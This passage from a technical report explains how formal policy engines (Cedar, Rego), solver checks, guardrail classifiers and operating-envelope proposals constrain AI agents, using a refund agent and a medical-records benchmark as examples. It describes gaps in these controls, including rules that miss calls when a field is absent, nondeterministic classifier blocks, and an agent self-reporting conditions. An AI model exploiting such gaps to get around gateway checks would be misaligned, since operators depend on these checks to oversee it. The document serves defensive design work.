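|---|---|
| A permit never applies | The customer's tier must be both "Gold" and "Platinum" |
| A permit always applies | The quantity is at least 100, or below 100 |
| A forbid cancels a permit | Gold customers may get refunds below 100, but a forbid blocks all their refunds below 500 |

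The impossible permit had "and" where it needed "or", a mistake that people and language models both make. A permit that always applies can be correct, since a shop may want to let everyone look up a product. AgentCore runs these analyses when somebody attaches policies to a gateway, and rejects the change with an explanation if it finds such an error.

Comparison is especially useful when an edit's effect is easy to misread. In another AWS example, a permit allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains limited-edition products. Somebody adds a second condition to the `unless` clause, that the quantity must exceed 200. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction. Cedar Analysis reports the new policy as more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds.

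Splitting a policy can instead make it less permissive. In an AWS example, a permit that lets users view their own photos and anyone's public photos is split into two permits and a forbid on private photos. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the forbid also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Moving the privacy condition into an `unless` clause on the second permit restores the original meaning.

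A comparison's result holds only for the schema it used. Cutler and colleagues replaced a policy that covered a list of actions with separate policies, each naming one action, and the solver confirmed that the two versions were equivalent. They then added a new action to the schema as a child of one on the list. The versions were no longer equivalent, because the old policy used `in`, which covers children, and the new ones used `==`, which doesn't. A shop should therefore repeat its comparisons whenever the schema changes, even if the policies haven't.

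Cedar's command-line tool also has a `symcc` command with separate checks for containment, equivalence and overlap. The command's `never-errors` option can catch the integer overflow that validation misses, because the solver would return an amount that causes it. Each run covers one combination of principal type, action and resource type, so a complete review needs a script that runs every combination. The command ignores policy templates, which are policies with blanks for a principal or resource, and prints a warning. A shop that grants most of its permissions through templates would therefore be checking only a small part of its rules.

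### What the proofs about Cedar cover

These results are reliable only if the translation from Cedar into solver formulas is correct. Cutler and colleagues proved the translation correct by hand, but only for part of the language. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) replaces their proof with proofs that Lean checks, and covers all of Cedar 4.4. The proofs run to about 21,700 lines, nearly ten times the length of the programs they verify, and they exposed subtle bugs in the translation during development.

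The solver's examples may not correspond to real requests. In one case, the solver returned a course catalogue in which the category "All" was its own ancestor, which Cedar doesn't allow. The solver's values also cover infinitely many possible entities, while a real request comes with a finite set. A program called the extractor then repairs the hierarchy and keeps only the relevant entities. Torlak proved that the result is always a valid Cedar request on which the policies behave as the solver found.

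The proofs establish two properties of an analysis. It is sound, meaning that if it reports containment, no valid request breaks it. It is also complete, meaning that any counterexample it reports is real. Not everything around the analysis has the same backing:

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| Cedar's model denies by default, and forbids override permits | Proved in Lean |
| The solver formula means the same as the policy | Proved in Lean |
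| A reported counterexample is a valid request | Proved in Lean, if the solver is correct |
| The solver's answers are correct | Trusted |
| The production code in Rust behaves like the Lean model | Tested on random inputs |
| The facts sent with a request are true and complete | Not covered |
| The policy expresses what the shop wanted | Not covered |

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) criticises the reliance on random tests in this list. It proposes generating the enforcement code from the specification, together with a proof that the two correspond, instead of writing an engine by hand. That would give a stronger guarantee, but for most deployers the issues in the last two rows of the table are more likely to cause trouble than a disagreement between Cedar's Rust code and its model.

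The proofs assume that every entity mentioned in a request or policy has an entry in the data, so the analysis can't detect that a missing entry for phones would weaken the shop's forbid on electronics. The proofs also don't cover the code that prepares requests. In an experiment described in *Beyond Policy Engines*, a payment needed a certain number of approvals, but an adapter counted the eligible ones before Cedar received the request, so a proof about the policy would not reveal a mistake in the counting.

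The analysis is fast in practice. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight sample applications published by Cedar's developers. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The tool found redundant or overshadowed policies in three of the eight applications, which suggests that such checks help even specialists.

AWS has long used a similar analyser, Zelkova, to check permissions in its cloud, running it about a billion times a day. Unlike Cedar's analyser, Zelkova can raise false alarms, because its translation is sound but not complete.

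### What exists for Rego

Rego authors mostly rely on tests. Open Policy Agent provides `opa check`, which looks for errors in a policy without running it, and `opa test`, which runs the author's test cases. According to *RegoMender* (2026), developers still repair faulty Rego policies largely by hand, running these commands, interpreting the failures and revising the code. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a generated Rego policy as correct if it compiles, passes a style checker called Regal, and allows the test requests it should allow and denies those it should deny. A policy with AWS's boundary error would meet that standard unless one of the tests used exactly 500 dollars.

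No tool comparable to Cedar Analysis appears to be in general use for Rego. Cutler and colleagues' argument from Datalog explains this only in part, because it depends on recursive rules, which Rego restricts. Even without recursion, equivalence is undecidable because Rego rules can search data of any size and combine these searches with negation. Snyk, a security company, cites the restriction on recursion as a reason why evaluation always ends, but that doesn't provide a general way to compare two policies.

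Other features cause more practical difficulties:

- **Calls to outside services.** A solver can't determine what a network request will return. It could treat the answer as an arbitrary value, but would then report many differences that never occur.
- **Custom functions.** Microsoft's *regorus 0.9.1*, another engine for Rego, lets developers add functions written in Rust that keep information between calls. An analyser would need a separate description of each one.
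- **Optional declarations.** A solver needs the possible inputs as well as the rules. *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025) objects that Rego has no separate specification of the attributes a policy requires. An author can supply a JSON Schema, but Cutler and colleagues note that nobody has proved the resulting type checks sound.

Regular expressions are less of an obstacle than one might expect, since Zelkova already analyses policies that need them.

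A simple Rego policy can still be analysed. The shop's refund rule contains only comparisons, so a developer could translate it into a solver formula in a few minutes. But the developer might make a mistake in the translation, or somebody might later change the Rego and forget to update the formula. A program that translated a small subset of Rego and rejected any policy outside it would be more reliable. The shop would then have to give up most of the freedom for which people choose Rego, at least in the rules it wanted to compare.

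Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a solver-based verifier for another policy notation, CEL, a small language for writing conditions. In its example, a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and somebody rewrites it to state the production test only once but leaves out the brackets around the two ports. The test then applies only to port 80, so port 443 is allowed everywhere. An equivalence check finds the difference between the two versions.

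### Comparing a deployment with a system's limits

A containment check can also show whether a system suits a place where somebody wants to use it. The deployment then takes the role of A and the system's ODD the role of B. In ASAM's comparison of a city with an automated vehicle, the formula is

City(x) ∧ ¬Vehicle(x),

and any solution is a situation that the vehicle may meet but can't handle.

| Attribute | City | Vehicle | Gap |
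|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Sun, rain, fog, snow | Sun, rain | Fog and snow |
| Traffic density | Low, medium, high | Low, medium | High |
| Road users | All except lorries | All except cyclists | Cyclists |
| Roads | Urban roads, ramps, highway exits | Urban roads | Ramps and exits, in restrictive mode |
| Speed | Other traffic up to 60 km/h | Own speed up to 50 km/h | None |

The vehicle's ability to handle lorries is irrelevant because the city has none. ASAM's written list of gaps omits the ramps and highway exits, although they appear in its diagram of the city and not in the vehicle's. They are gaps unless the vehicle's ODD is in permissive mode, which would allow the vehicle to use them. A program comparing the two specifications would detect this difference and would have to apply one mode or the other.

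The author of a specification has to declare separate speed attributes for other traffic and for the vehicle itself, so that a program doesn't report a false gap in speed. ASAM adds that the vehicle's own speed can matter, for instance on a highway that admits only vehicles capable of 60 km/h.

A solver usually returns one example at a time. It might produce a foggy road with cyclists, which proves that the vehicle isn't ready but doesn't show that fog and cyclists are separate problems. The author can list the separate problems by checking one attribute at a time, with all the others fixed at values that both specifications allow. Finding problems that occur only in combination, such as rain on a motorway, still requires the full check.

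Suppose the online shop wants to use its refund agent in a German branch, where customers write in German or English and pay in euros. The shop should compare this deployment with the agent's ODD and with its permission policy separately. The first comparison shows that the ODD doesn't cover messages in German, so the shop must either test the agent in German or send those messages to a person. The second shows that the policy doesn't permit refunds in euros, which a manager can authorise. The shop should also check the currency of each limit, because a branch limit of 300 euros would appear to fall within a policy limit written as 500 with no currency.

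The shop can run one more comparison before it launches the agent anywhere, between what the policy permits and what the ODD covers:

Policy(x) ∧ ¬ODD(x)

For the policies written so far, the solver would return a 40-dollar refund requested in Spanish. John may issue it, the amount is small and the currency is right, but the shop never tested the agent in Spanish. The check works only if both specifications use the same attributes. Since the tool call doesn't contain the language of the request, somebody has to add it to the shared vocabulary before the solver can find the problem.

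## Producing, testing and enforcing the rules with existing tools

A solver can compare two specifications only after somebody has written both in a form it accepts. The online shop's limits start as sentences in a staff handbook, and each must go through several stages before it can block a tool call. Cedar and Open Policy Agent have tools for nearly all of these stages, but OpenODD has tools for only some.

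| Stage | OpenODD | Cedar | Open Policy Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Cognisarc's editor, Pkl templates | AgentCore's authoring service | Text editors |
| Formatting | Ordinary YAML formatters | `cedar format` | `opa fmt` |
| Checking names and types | Cognisarc's editor, Pkl templates | `cedar validate` | `opa check`, with a JSON Schema |
| Finding suspicious rules | VeriODD, for contradictions | Cedar Analysis | Regal, for style |
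| Running test cases | VeriODD | `cedar authorize`, on sample requests | `opa test` |
| Comparing two versions | None | Cedar Analysis | None in general use |
| Trial without blocking | None | AgentCore's log-only mode | Logged decisions that the application ignores |
| Enforcement | None | AgentCore's gateway, Strands Agents | AI SDK's package, other gateways |

### Tools for OpenODD files

Cognisarc's editor seems to be the only product publicly documented as writing files that follow the released standard. VeriODD reads a YAML format that its developers had not yet fully aligned with version 1.0.0, and the Pkl templates export JSON in their own structure. So a team that writes an ODD in the editor may have to rewrite the file before VeriODD can check it.

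ASAM specifies how to represent the same ODD in YAML, in a table and in OpenSCENARIO, but there appears to be no public converter between the three. No simulator appears to document support for OpenODD 1.0.0 files either. Simulators are the tools most likely to add support, because some already run OpenSCENARIO tests and could use an ODD to sort those tests by whether they fall inside its boundary.

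The lack of an enforcement tool matters less to a carmaker, which writes its own software to compare current conditions with the design conditions. A shop that wanted to enforce an ODD at its gateway would have to translate it into Cedar or Rego by hand, or write a converter that correctly handled units and attributes the ODD doesn't mention.

### One rule on its way to the gateway

Suppose the shop's handbook says "Large refunds need a recent approval." No tool can translate this reliably. AWS advises stating the threshold and its boundary, the time window, the field that connects one event to another, and whether the rule covers attempts or only successful calls. A usable version would be "Any refund above 500 dollars needs a supervisor's approval, given for the same order within the past hour."

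AgentCore's authoring service takes such a document and a schema generated from the agent's tool descriptions. It first splits compound sentences into separate rules and sets aside those the policy language can't express. A language model translates the rest into Dogwood, and the Dogwood compiler checks the syntax and the names. If the compiler rejects a policy, the service sends the error messages back to the model, which can retry a limited number of times. The author receives each finished policy next to the sentence it came from, along with a list of the rules the service set aside.

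For the approval rule, the result should look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 500 }
unless temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Staff__approve"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.order_id: context.input.order_id,
    output.approved: true
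  }
};
```

For plain Cedar policies, AWS also runs Cedar Analysis, but that doesn't cover conditions on history, so the shop has to rely on test requests for this rule:

| Refund | Approval | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 dollars | None | Allow |
| 501 dollars | None | Deny |
| 650 dollars | For a different order | Deny |
| 650 dollars | For this order, 61 minutes ago | Deny |
| 650 dollars | For this order, 10 minutes ago | Allow |

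The last test fails if the shop keeps its original permit policy, which covers only refunds of up to 500 dollars. The approval lifts the prohibition, but no permit matches, so the engine still denies the refund. The shop has to remove the amount from the permit and set the limit only in the `forbid`. A validator wouldn't find this mistake, because both policies are well formed.

The next stage is a trial on realistic traffic. When administrators attach a set of policies to an AWS gateway, they can choose to enforce the decisions or only log them. In log-only mode, the shop can look for legitimate refunds that the rule would have blocked. The trial should run on a separate gateway, because switching the live one to log-only would also suspend the rules already in force. The shop can also use the trial to measure delays, since InfoQ (2026) reports that evaluation time can depend on the length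 of the event log.

With Open Policy Agent, the shop would write the rule in Rego, format it with `opa fmt`, check it with `opa check` and Regal, and put the five requests in a file for `opa test`. The application would have to supply the earlier approvals as input. During the trial, it could log each decision without enforcing it.

### Mistakes that the compiler accepts

AWS's authoring service produces policies that compile but don't always match the source document's meaning. In AWS's example, a bank's rule forbids transfers unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for that account in the previous 15 minutes. The service translated this into a permit with the verification as its condition. That permit is enough on its own, because Dogwood denies by default. But if the bank's document also let customers move up to 1,000 dollars between their own accounts, and the service turned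 that sentence into a second permit, the agent could make those transfers without verifying the caller. Under the convention AWS describes in the same post, a rule that limits something should become a `forbid`, which would prevent this.

Measurements suggest that such mistakes are common. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, gave language models a written requirement and a schema for each of 375 test scenarios and asked them to write a Cedar policy in one attempt. They then used Cedar's solver to compare each policy with formal conditions that the models had not received.

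| Model | Valid policies | Correct policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 99.7% | 48.0% |

One of their scenarios shows how a valid policy goes wrong. In business hours, a finance manager may pay any approved invoice, and may also pay an unapproved one from the corporate network. Outside business hours, the manager may not pay anything. With h for business hours, a for an approved invoice and n for the network, the requirement is

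h ∧ (a ∨ n).

An author who writes the network exception as a separate permit gets

(h ∧ a) ∨ n,

which lets a manager in the office issue payments at ten in the evening. Each permit looks reasonable by itself.

Zhou and colleagues count a policy as correct only if it passes every check for its scenario. Claude Opus 5 passed 73 per cent of the individual checks, but it passed every check in fewer than a third of scenarios. The strict standard seems right for permissions, since one gap can be enough for an attacker.

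The researchers trained the two small, open Qwen models in two stages. The first stage used 4,386 examples of requirements with verified policies and produced most of the improvement. The second used reinforcement learning, in which the solver's failed checks and counterexamples guided new attempts. It added 4 percentage points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger, or 15 and 6 more correct scenarios. The researchers ran the training only once for each model, so the larger model's gain could be due to chance.

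The solver's feedback also helps without further training. After the first stage, the smaller model wrote a correct policy in 43 per cent of scenarios. When the researchers gave it the failed checks and counterexamples and asked for a repair, the figure rose to 64 per cent. When told only that the policy had failed, the model improved by 2 points. A team that uses a model to draft its policies therefore has good reason to return the solver's counterexample instead of just asking the model to try again.

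Training on one organisation's vocabulary had a much larger effect. After training on 1,024 examples that all used the same schema and six actions, the smaller model solved 243 of 256 new combinations of rules, up from 20. A company that writes hundreds of policies over one schema might find such training worthwhile. The refund agent has only four conditions, so a person can write them by hand.

### Fixing the target before writing the policy

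The formal conditions in RAISE come from AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues. In AutoCedar, a reviewer approves a formal version of each requirement before a model writes the policy. The approved versions are combined into floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which are limits on what it may allow. For the shop, a floor would require the policy to allow John's refund of exactly 500 dollars, and a ceiling would rule out a refund of 501. The AWS policy that tests for less than 500 would fail the floor.

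When a policy fails a check, AutoCedar indicates whether the model should tighten or loosen it and supplies a counterexample if the solver has one. In a test on 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 produced a passing policy for 85 with one attempt and no feedback, for 94 when it could revise the policy using Cedar's own error reports, and for all 100 with AutoCedar's fuller feedback. AutoCedar also succeeded on all 221 tasks of the researchers' benchmark, CedarBench, at a mean cost below five cents a task. Each task came with its floors and ceilings, so these results show that a model can reach a formal target but don't test whether the target is right.

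A separate set of 200 cases tests that. AutoCedar, running on GPT-6-Luna, wrote a policy that matched an independent reference policy in 178 of them, and three runs didn't finish. In the other 19, the policy passed every check, but the checks were wrong. In 17 of those, a floor required the policy to allow something the reference denied, so most of these errors made the policy too permissive.

This error rate also matters for RAISE, because some of the failures attributed to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 may be similar errors in the checks. AutoCedar's targets were wrong in about a tenth of the finished cases, and a similar rate would be far too low to explain why two thirds of those two models' policies failed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may have learned during training how AutoCedar interprets ambiguous sentences, which would give them another advantage.

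Many errors start with the schema, which defines the vocabulary for writing policies. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, members of a musician's band may download the tracks of an unreleased album. If the schema only gives each user a text field for a role, the policy ends up with the condition `principal.role == "band member"`, which lets a member of any band download them. The schema needs to connect each track to its album, the album to a band and the band to its members. No later check can detect a missing connection, because the policy and the target it is checked against use the same inadequate vocabulary.

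Vatsa and colleagues also derived 316 requests with known answers from three older sets of real requirements, for course registration, conference management and health records. AutoCedar's schemas could express 270 of the requests, and its policies decided 268 correctly. Policies that the model wrote directly could express 253 but decided only 109 correctly. On the health records, the direct method produced actions and resources so broad that they could express nearly every request, but the policy could not distinguish the cases that mattered.

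The study did not evaluate AutoCedar with human reviewers. In a separate comparison, 14 participants preferred AutoCedar's policies to directly generated ones in 82 of 98 answers. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an employee who has to approve many formal conditions in a short time would notice an incorrect one.

### Coverage in a medical records benchmark

An agent's instructions are less tidy than the requirements in these tests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents read and update electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and hand-coded the enforcement of 23 of them.

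The new pipeline generates a Cedar schema from the tool descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro then writes policies from the agent's instructions and the 88 rules. Cedar's tools check the policies for errors and contradictions, and another model judges whether they match the text. Mondl and colleagues tested the finished policies on recorded runs of the agent and counted a run as blocked if Cedar would have denied any of its calls.

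| Recorded runs | Unsafe under the 23 hand-coded rules | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked, among runs with a write attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, raw web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% (91 of 300) | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools | 23.0% | 57.7% (173 of 300) | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools and hand-coded rules | 0% | 55.7% (167 of 300) | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial tasks, raw web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% (36 of 50) | 34 of 34 |
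| Adversarial tasks, typed tools | 62.0% | 82.0% (41 of 50) | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial tasks, typed tools and hand-coded rules | 0% | 85.7% (42 of 49) | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues conclude that their policies cover more of the 88 rules than the hand-coded version. Cedar still found violations in the rows with hand-coded rules, which supports this conclusion. With raw web requests, however, Cedar blocked fewer runs than Hong and colleagues had judged unsafe. The paper also gives no count of the rules covered. Of the 39 prohibitions in its appendix, 19 cite the written policy and 20 cite the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server. Claude Opus 4.7 copied additional constraints from that code to make the comparison fair.

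The study measured coverage, not whether an agent could still do its job. On ordinary tasks, Cedar would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. The users in these tasks weren't trying to cause harm, so many of the refusals may have been unnecessary. The two rules that denied the most calls, 416 each, both test whether the agent restated the patient's identity and got the user's confirmation before writing. Any recorded run without that exchange fails, even if the agent wrote the right thing. A live agent might respond to a denial by asking for confirmation and then succeed, but a recording can't show that.

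Two of the published rules conflict, which makes ordinary work even harder. A rule copied from the server's code rejects an order for a test or referral if its priority is set to anything but "stat", the medical term for immediate. A rule from the written policy rejects "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. A routine order can therefore pass both rules only if the agent leaves the priority out. The rules belong to different Cedar actions, so an analysis that examines one action at a time wouldn't find the conflict.

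In Mondl and colleagues' totals, Cedar blocked 173 ordinary runs with typed tools, 79 of which included a write attempt. It therefore blocked 94 runs without one, which contradicts their description of such runs as impossible to block. Several rules apply to reading, including one against requesting more than 50 records at once and one against continuing after a tool error.

Many of the rules search the call's arguments as a single string of JSON text. For example, a rule that should stop queries without a patient looks for the text `"patient_id":null`. If an agent leaves out `patient_id`, that text never appears and the rule doesn't apply. The search would also fail if the software put a space after the colon. The policy set starts with a permit for everything, so a call missed by this rule is allowed unless another rule catches it. The rule for the 50-record limit at first searched for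 particular numbers and missed others, such as 75. The researchers fixed this by declaring the field as a whole number and comparing it with `>`.

### Rules that don't reduce to a condition

Mondl and colleagues wrote no Cedar rules for four of the policy's eight sections, which concern how the agent presents itself, explains its reasoning, describes its actions and refuses misuse. They also left out single rules from other sections, such as those against guessing missing details and reporting success without checking. All of these concern what the agent writes or why it acts, which the arguments of a tool call don't contain.

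AWS identifies four reasons why its authoring service sets a rule aside:

| Reason | A similar rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The rule names no action | "Treat every customer fairly" |
| It asks the engine to change something | "Remove phone numbers before saving a note" |
| The language has no function for it | "No refunds on public holidays" |
| It reaches beyond one session | "At most ten refunds a day per customer, over all conversations" |

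The last two rules are still precise, so the shop could enforce them elsewhere, for instance by having its application keep a list of holidays and a count for each customer. Removing phone numbers is also a job for the application. AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* describes a detector that returns the position of each piece of sensitive text it finds, so the application can mask that text. Fair treatment belongs in the agent's instructions and evaluations.

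Rules about intent are harder than this table suggests. Suppose the shop wants to refuse refunds to customers who lie about damage. The tool call may contain `reason: "damaged"`, but that only records the customer's claim, which may be false. The shop could require a photograph, or limit each customer to two damage claims a year. A policy engine can enforce either rule, but the limit would deny an honest customer a refund for a third broken parcel and could still let a dishonest customer get two refunds. Somebody has to decide whether the substitute is close enough to the original rule, and should record that it is a substitute.

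### Classifier scores as conditions

For rules about the content of free text, a policy can use a classifier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced this on 17 June 2026. When a request reaches the gateway, the service runs the classifier on a chosen field and gives the policy a score between 0 and 1. To keep phone numbers out of refund notes, the shop could add this condition to a `forbid`:

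```
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(["PHONE"], [context.input.note])
    .maxConfidenceScore().greaterThan(decimal("0.3"))
};
```

Jinno (2026) tested the feature in July 2026 in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The feature offers filters for harmful content (default threshold 0.2), prompt attacks (0.4) and sensitive information (0.2). A filter for violent content blocked an English threat and allowed "hello". But when Jinno sent the same Japanese threat four times to a gateway in front of a language model, the gateway blocked it only three times, probably because the score varied around the threshold.

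AWS recommends Cedar partly because identical requests always get the same decision. When a policy uses a classifier's score, that holds only if the score is also the same. Somebody also has to choose the threshold, and the sensible way is to collect scores in log-only mode and count the false alarms and misses at several thresholds. A solver could at best treat the score as an arbitrary number, so it could prove that a score of 0.4 leads to a denial, but not that a particular note will get that score.

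An error in an ordinary Cedar `forbid` can let a request through, but in one case an error in a guardrail condition blocked requests instead. When Jinno wrote one policy for two model services, the gateway reported a missing attribute and denied every request to one of them, including harmless ones. Writing a separate policy for each service solved the problem. A team that uses both kinds of condition should test each with an attribute missing.

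Guardrails can also check the response to a call. A rule marked `suppressOutput` can withhold a response that contains an email address, for instance. The action has already happened by then, so such a rule can keep a customer's email address from the agent but can't undo a refund. In Jinno's tests, the gateway couldn't evaluate responses streamed in pieces, so it blocked them all.

### What reaches the gateway

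The engine can test only the values that arrive with a request or that the gateway has recorded. For the refund agent they come from these places:

| Value | Source | Can the model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's identity | Login token | No |
| Time | Gateway's clock | No |
| Refund amount | Tool call | Yes, but the tool pays the amount that the policy checked |
| Order's currency | Earlier response from the order database | No |
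| Earlier refunds | Session history or the shop's own database | No, if the application controls the session ID |
| Language of the message | None by default | Depends on who supplies it |
| Version of the agent's model | None by default | Depends on who supplies it |

The last two conditions belong to the agent's ODD. A permission policy mostly needs facts that a business already records, such as names, amounts and times. An ODD also lists conditions of the agent's situation, and somebody has to build a sensor to detect those.

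Much of a policy can end up in such sensors, as the medical rules show. Mondl and colleagues' schema has about twenty fields that ordinary code calculates from the conversation before Cedar receives the request. One records whether the user asked for urgency, and the code sets it by searching for words such as "rush" and "hurry". Writing "no rush" would presumably set it too, and Cedar would then apply its rule correctly to a wrong value.

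Language is a similar case, because the refund call doesn't include the customer's message. AgentCore can also put a gateway in front of the agent itself. That gateway does receive the message, and Jinno's content filter worked there. But the three guardrail filters detect violence, attacks and personal details, and none identifies the language of a text.

The shop therefore needs its own language detector, and it has several ways to use the result:

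- The model could fill in a `language` argument in the refund call. This is the easiest option and the weakest, because the model would be reporting on its own competence.
- On its own Cedar server, the shop's application could run the detector and add the result to the context of each request. The policy should test `context has language` first, so that a failed detector leads to a denial.
- On AgentCore, where details from the login token become tags, the application could issue a token for each conversation with the language in it. The tag would be out of date if the customer switched from English to Spanish halfway through.
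- The application could run the detector on every message before the agent receives it, and send anything that isn't in English to a person.

The last option is probably the best for this shop. It handles a switch of language at the next message and also protects Spanish-speaking customers from bad answers that involve no tool call. But the language condition then exists only in the application's code, so Cedar's validator can't check it and people reading the policies won't see it.

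## Assembling a format for an agent's operating envelope

The refund agent's limits are now in several places. Gateway policies contain the amounts and the currency, the shop's application filters messages by language, and the record of what the shop tested is probably in a document that no software reads. An operating envelope, the full statement of the conditions and limits within which an agent should work, would put all of this in one file. There seems to be no adopted standard for such a file, but six proposals from 2026 each cover part of what is needed.

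### Proposals from assurance research

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an Agent Operational Envelope with five components. Its example is an agent that helps a financial company detect money laundering.

| Component | Money-laundering agent | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Π, permitted actions | File reports and escalate, but not approve loans | Issue refunds |
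| Σ, domain scope | Money laundering, identity checks, sanctions | Refunds and returns |
| Φ, safety properties | Never tell a customer about a report on them | Never refund an order twice |
| Γ, governance constraints | Named US regulations | Consumer law |
| Λ, autonomy level | L2: acts within bounds, escalates when unsure | L2 |

A run complies with the envelope if, at every step i, the action aᵢ and the situation sᵢ satisfy

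aᵢ ∈ Π ∧ domain(sᵢ) ⊆ Σ ∧ (every φ in Φ holds in sᵢ) ∧ (every γ in Γ holds for sᵢ and aᵢ).

This formula omits the autonomy level, so an agent at the lowest level, L0, where every action needs a person's approval, could act without approval and still comply. The example also states its safety properties in English, so somebody has to turn each one into a test. One of them, that the agent must always verify identity before account access, concerns the order of events, but φ evaluates a single situation, so the description of that situation would have to record whether the identity check had happened.

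The domain scope lists subjects and has no obvious place for conditions such as the language of a message. In a trial at a Vietnamese bank, Tuan and Sanyal found that a screening agent missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a configuration rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. A list of permitted actions or subjects would not have revealed that limit.

The envelope doesn't block anything while the agent runs. Software generates test scenarios from a formal description of an industry and its regulations, and the tested version of the agent receives a certificate marked Approved, Conditional or Rejected. In a pilot, these scenarios covered 48 per cent of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33 per cent for scenarios based on invented user personas. The advantage over prompting a language model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction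 for multiple tests. The method adds test cases just below and just above each numeric threshold, but refunds of $499.99 and $500.01 can't distinguish a limit of "500 or less" from "less than 500", so a tester also needs a refund of exactly $500.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft of September 2026, comes closer to a full envelope. A Profile's scope contains an autonomy tier, an ODD, the permitted and prohibited classes of action, and the controls around the agent. The Profile also records whether each entry came from a measurement, the deployed configuration, a signed document or a named owner's statement. An invalidation list gives the changes that void the Profile, such as a new model or tool. The Profiles in the worked examples expire after a month even if none of these changes occur.

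A Profile describes and tests the controls, but other software has to enforce them. Its action classes are also too broad for a policy engine. A refund of any amount would probably fall under "Move funds", and the 500-dollar limit would appear among the controls as a transaction cap. The draft standardises the structure of an ODD, but each institution decides what goes in it. Nobody has yet reported results from real deployments.

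Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, because the facts it needs become available at different times. Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. A user layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the house rules before the robot observes anything. An operational layer then uses sensor readings to check whether the robot is inside its ODD, and a functional layer prevents collisions while it moves. Each layer assumes that the layers before it have kept their guarantees. If the three layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

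p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

so three layers at 99 per cent each give at least 97 per cent.

The operational layer also sets the agent's autonomy level inside its ODD, the tools it may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint. If conditions get worse, the layer may tighten these limits but not loosen them. In the example, it blocks the visit to a room closed for a clinical procedure and lets the robot use a dim corridor at a limited speed. An agent can therefore leave part of its ODD without having to end the whole task.

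This position paper uses illustrative numbers and proposes no file format. Its order of checks also suits robots better than the refund agent, which receives the customer's message before it plans anything. The shop can therefore check the message's language before there is a refund to check against the policy. It still makes sense to keep the two checks separate, because they fail for different reasons.

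### Three Internet-Drafts

An Internet-Draft is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless updated. Three drafts from 2026 are relevant to operating envelopes. *Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026) and *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) each propose a file that describes a whole agent. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to carry a Rego policy between organisations.

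| Draft | Version | Intended status | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 02 | Standards Track | 19 September 2026 |
| AAIF | 00 | Informational | 27 December 2026 |
| Rego policy in OAuth | 00 | Standards Track | 11 December 2026 |

All three are individual drafts, so no IETF working group has adopted them. "Standards Track" is the status their authors hope for. The ADL draft has expired, and no successor seems to have appeared. A supplier that advertises support for one of these formats is following a proposal that may change or lapse.

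ADL denies by default. Its permissions cover the network, files, environment variables, commands, and resources such as memory and running time. They suit an agent that works on a computer, but they have no field for a refund limit. A tool can have a flag that requires confirmation, but the flag applies to the whole tool, so the shop would have to confirm every refund or none. The fallback settings cover only tool errors. Nederveld keeps evaluation reports in external records so that the file stays compact, and the format has no field for the agent's test conditions.

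AAIF requires the software that runs an agent to enforce its constraints, and forbids dropping them silently on import. It can also require a person's approval under a given condition, such as an amount above 500 dollars, and set a time limit for the answer. It allows several small expression languages for writing the condition.

Under AAIF, a platform that imports an agent must treat any condition written in an unfamiliar expression language as unsatisfied, and then follow the agent's declared safety level. At the lowest level, "minimal", the platform logs a warning and skips the feature, so an approval rule could disappear because the platform couldn't read its condition. At the "strict" and "regulated" levels, the platform must reject the agent, so an agent that pays out money should use one of those.

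OAuth is the protocol behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one application access another. Under Liu and colleagues' proposal, an agent writes a Rego policy that limits its own behaviour and asks an authorisation server to approve it. The agent then carries the approved policy in its access token, and each service it calls evaluates the policy. The policy must return true or false, so it can't return "requires approval", which Rego would otherwise allow.

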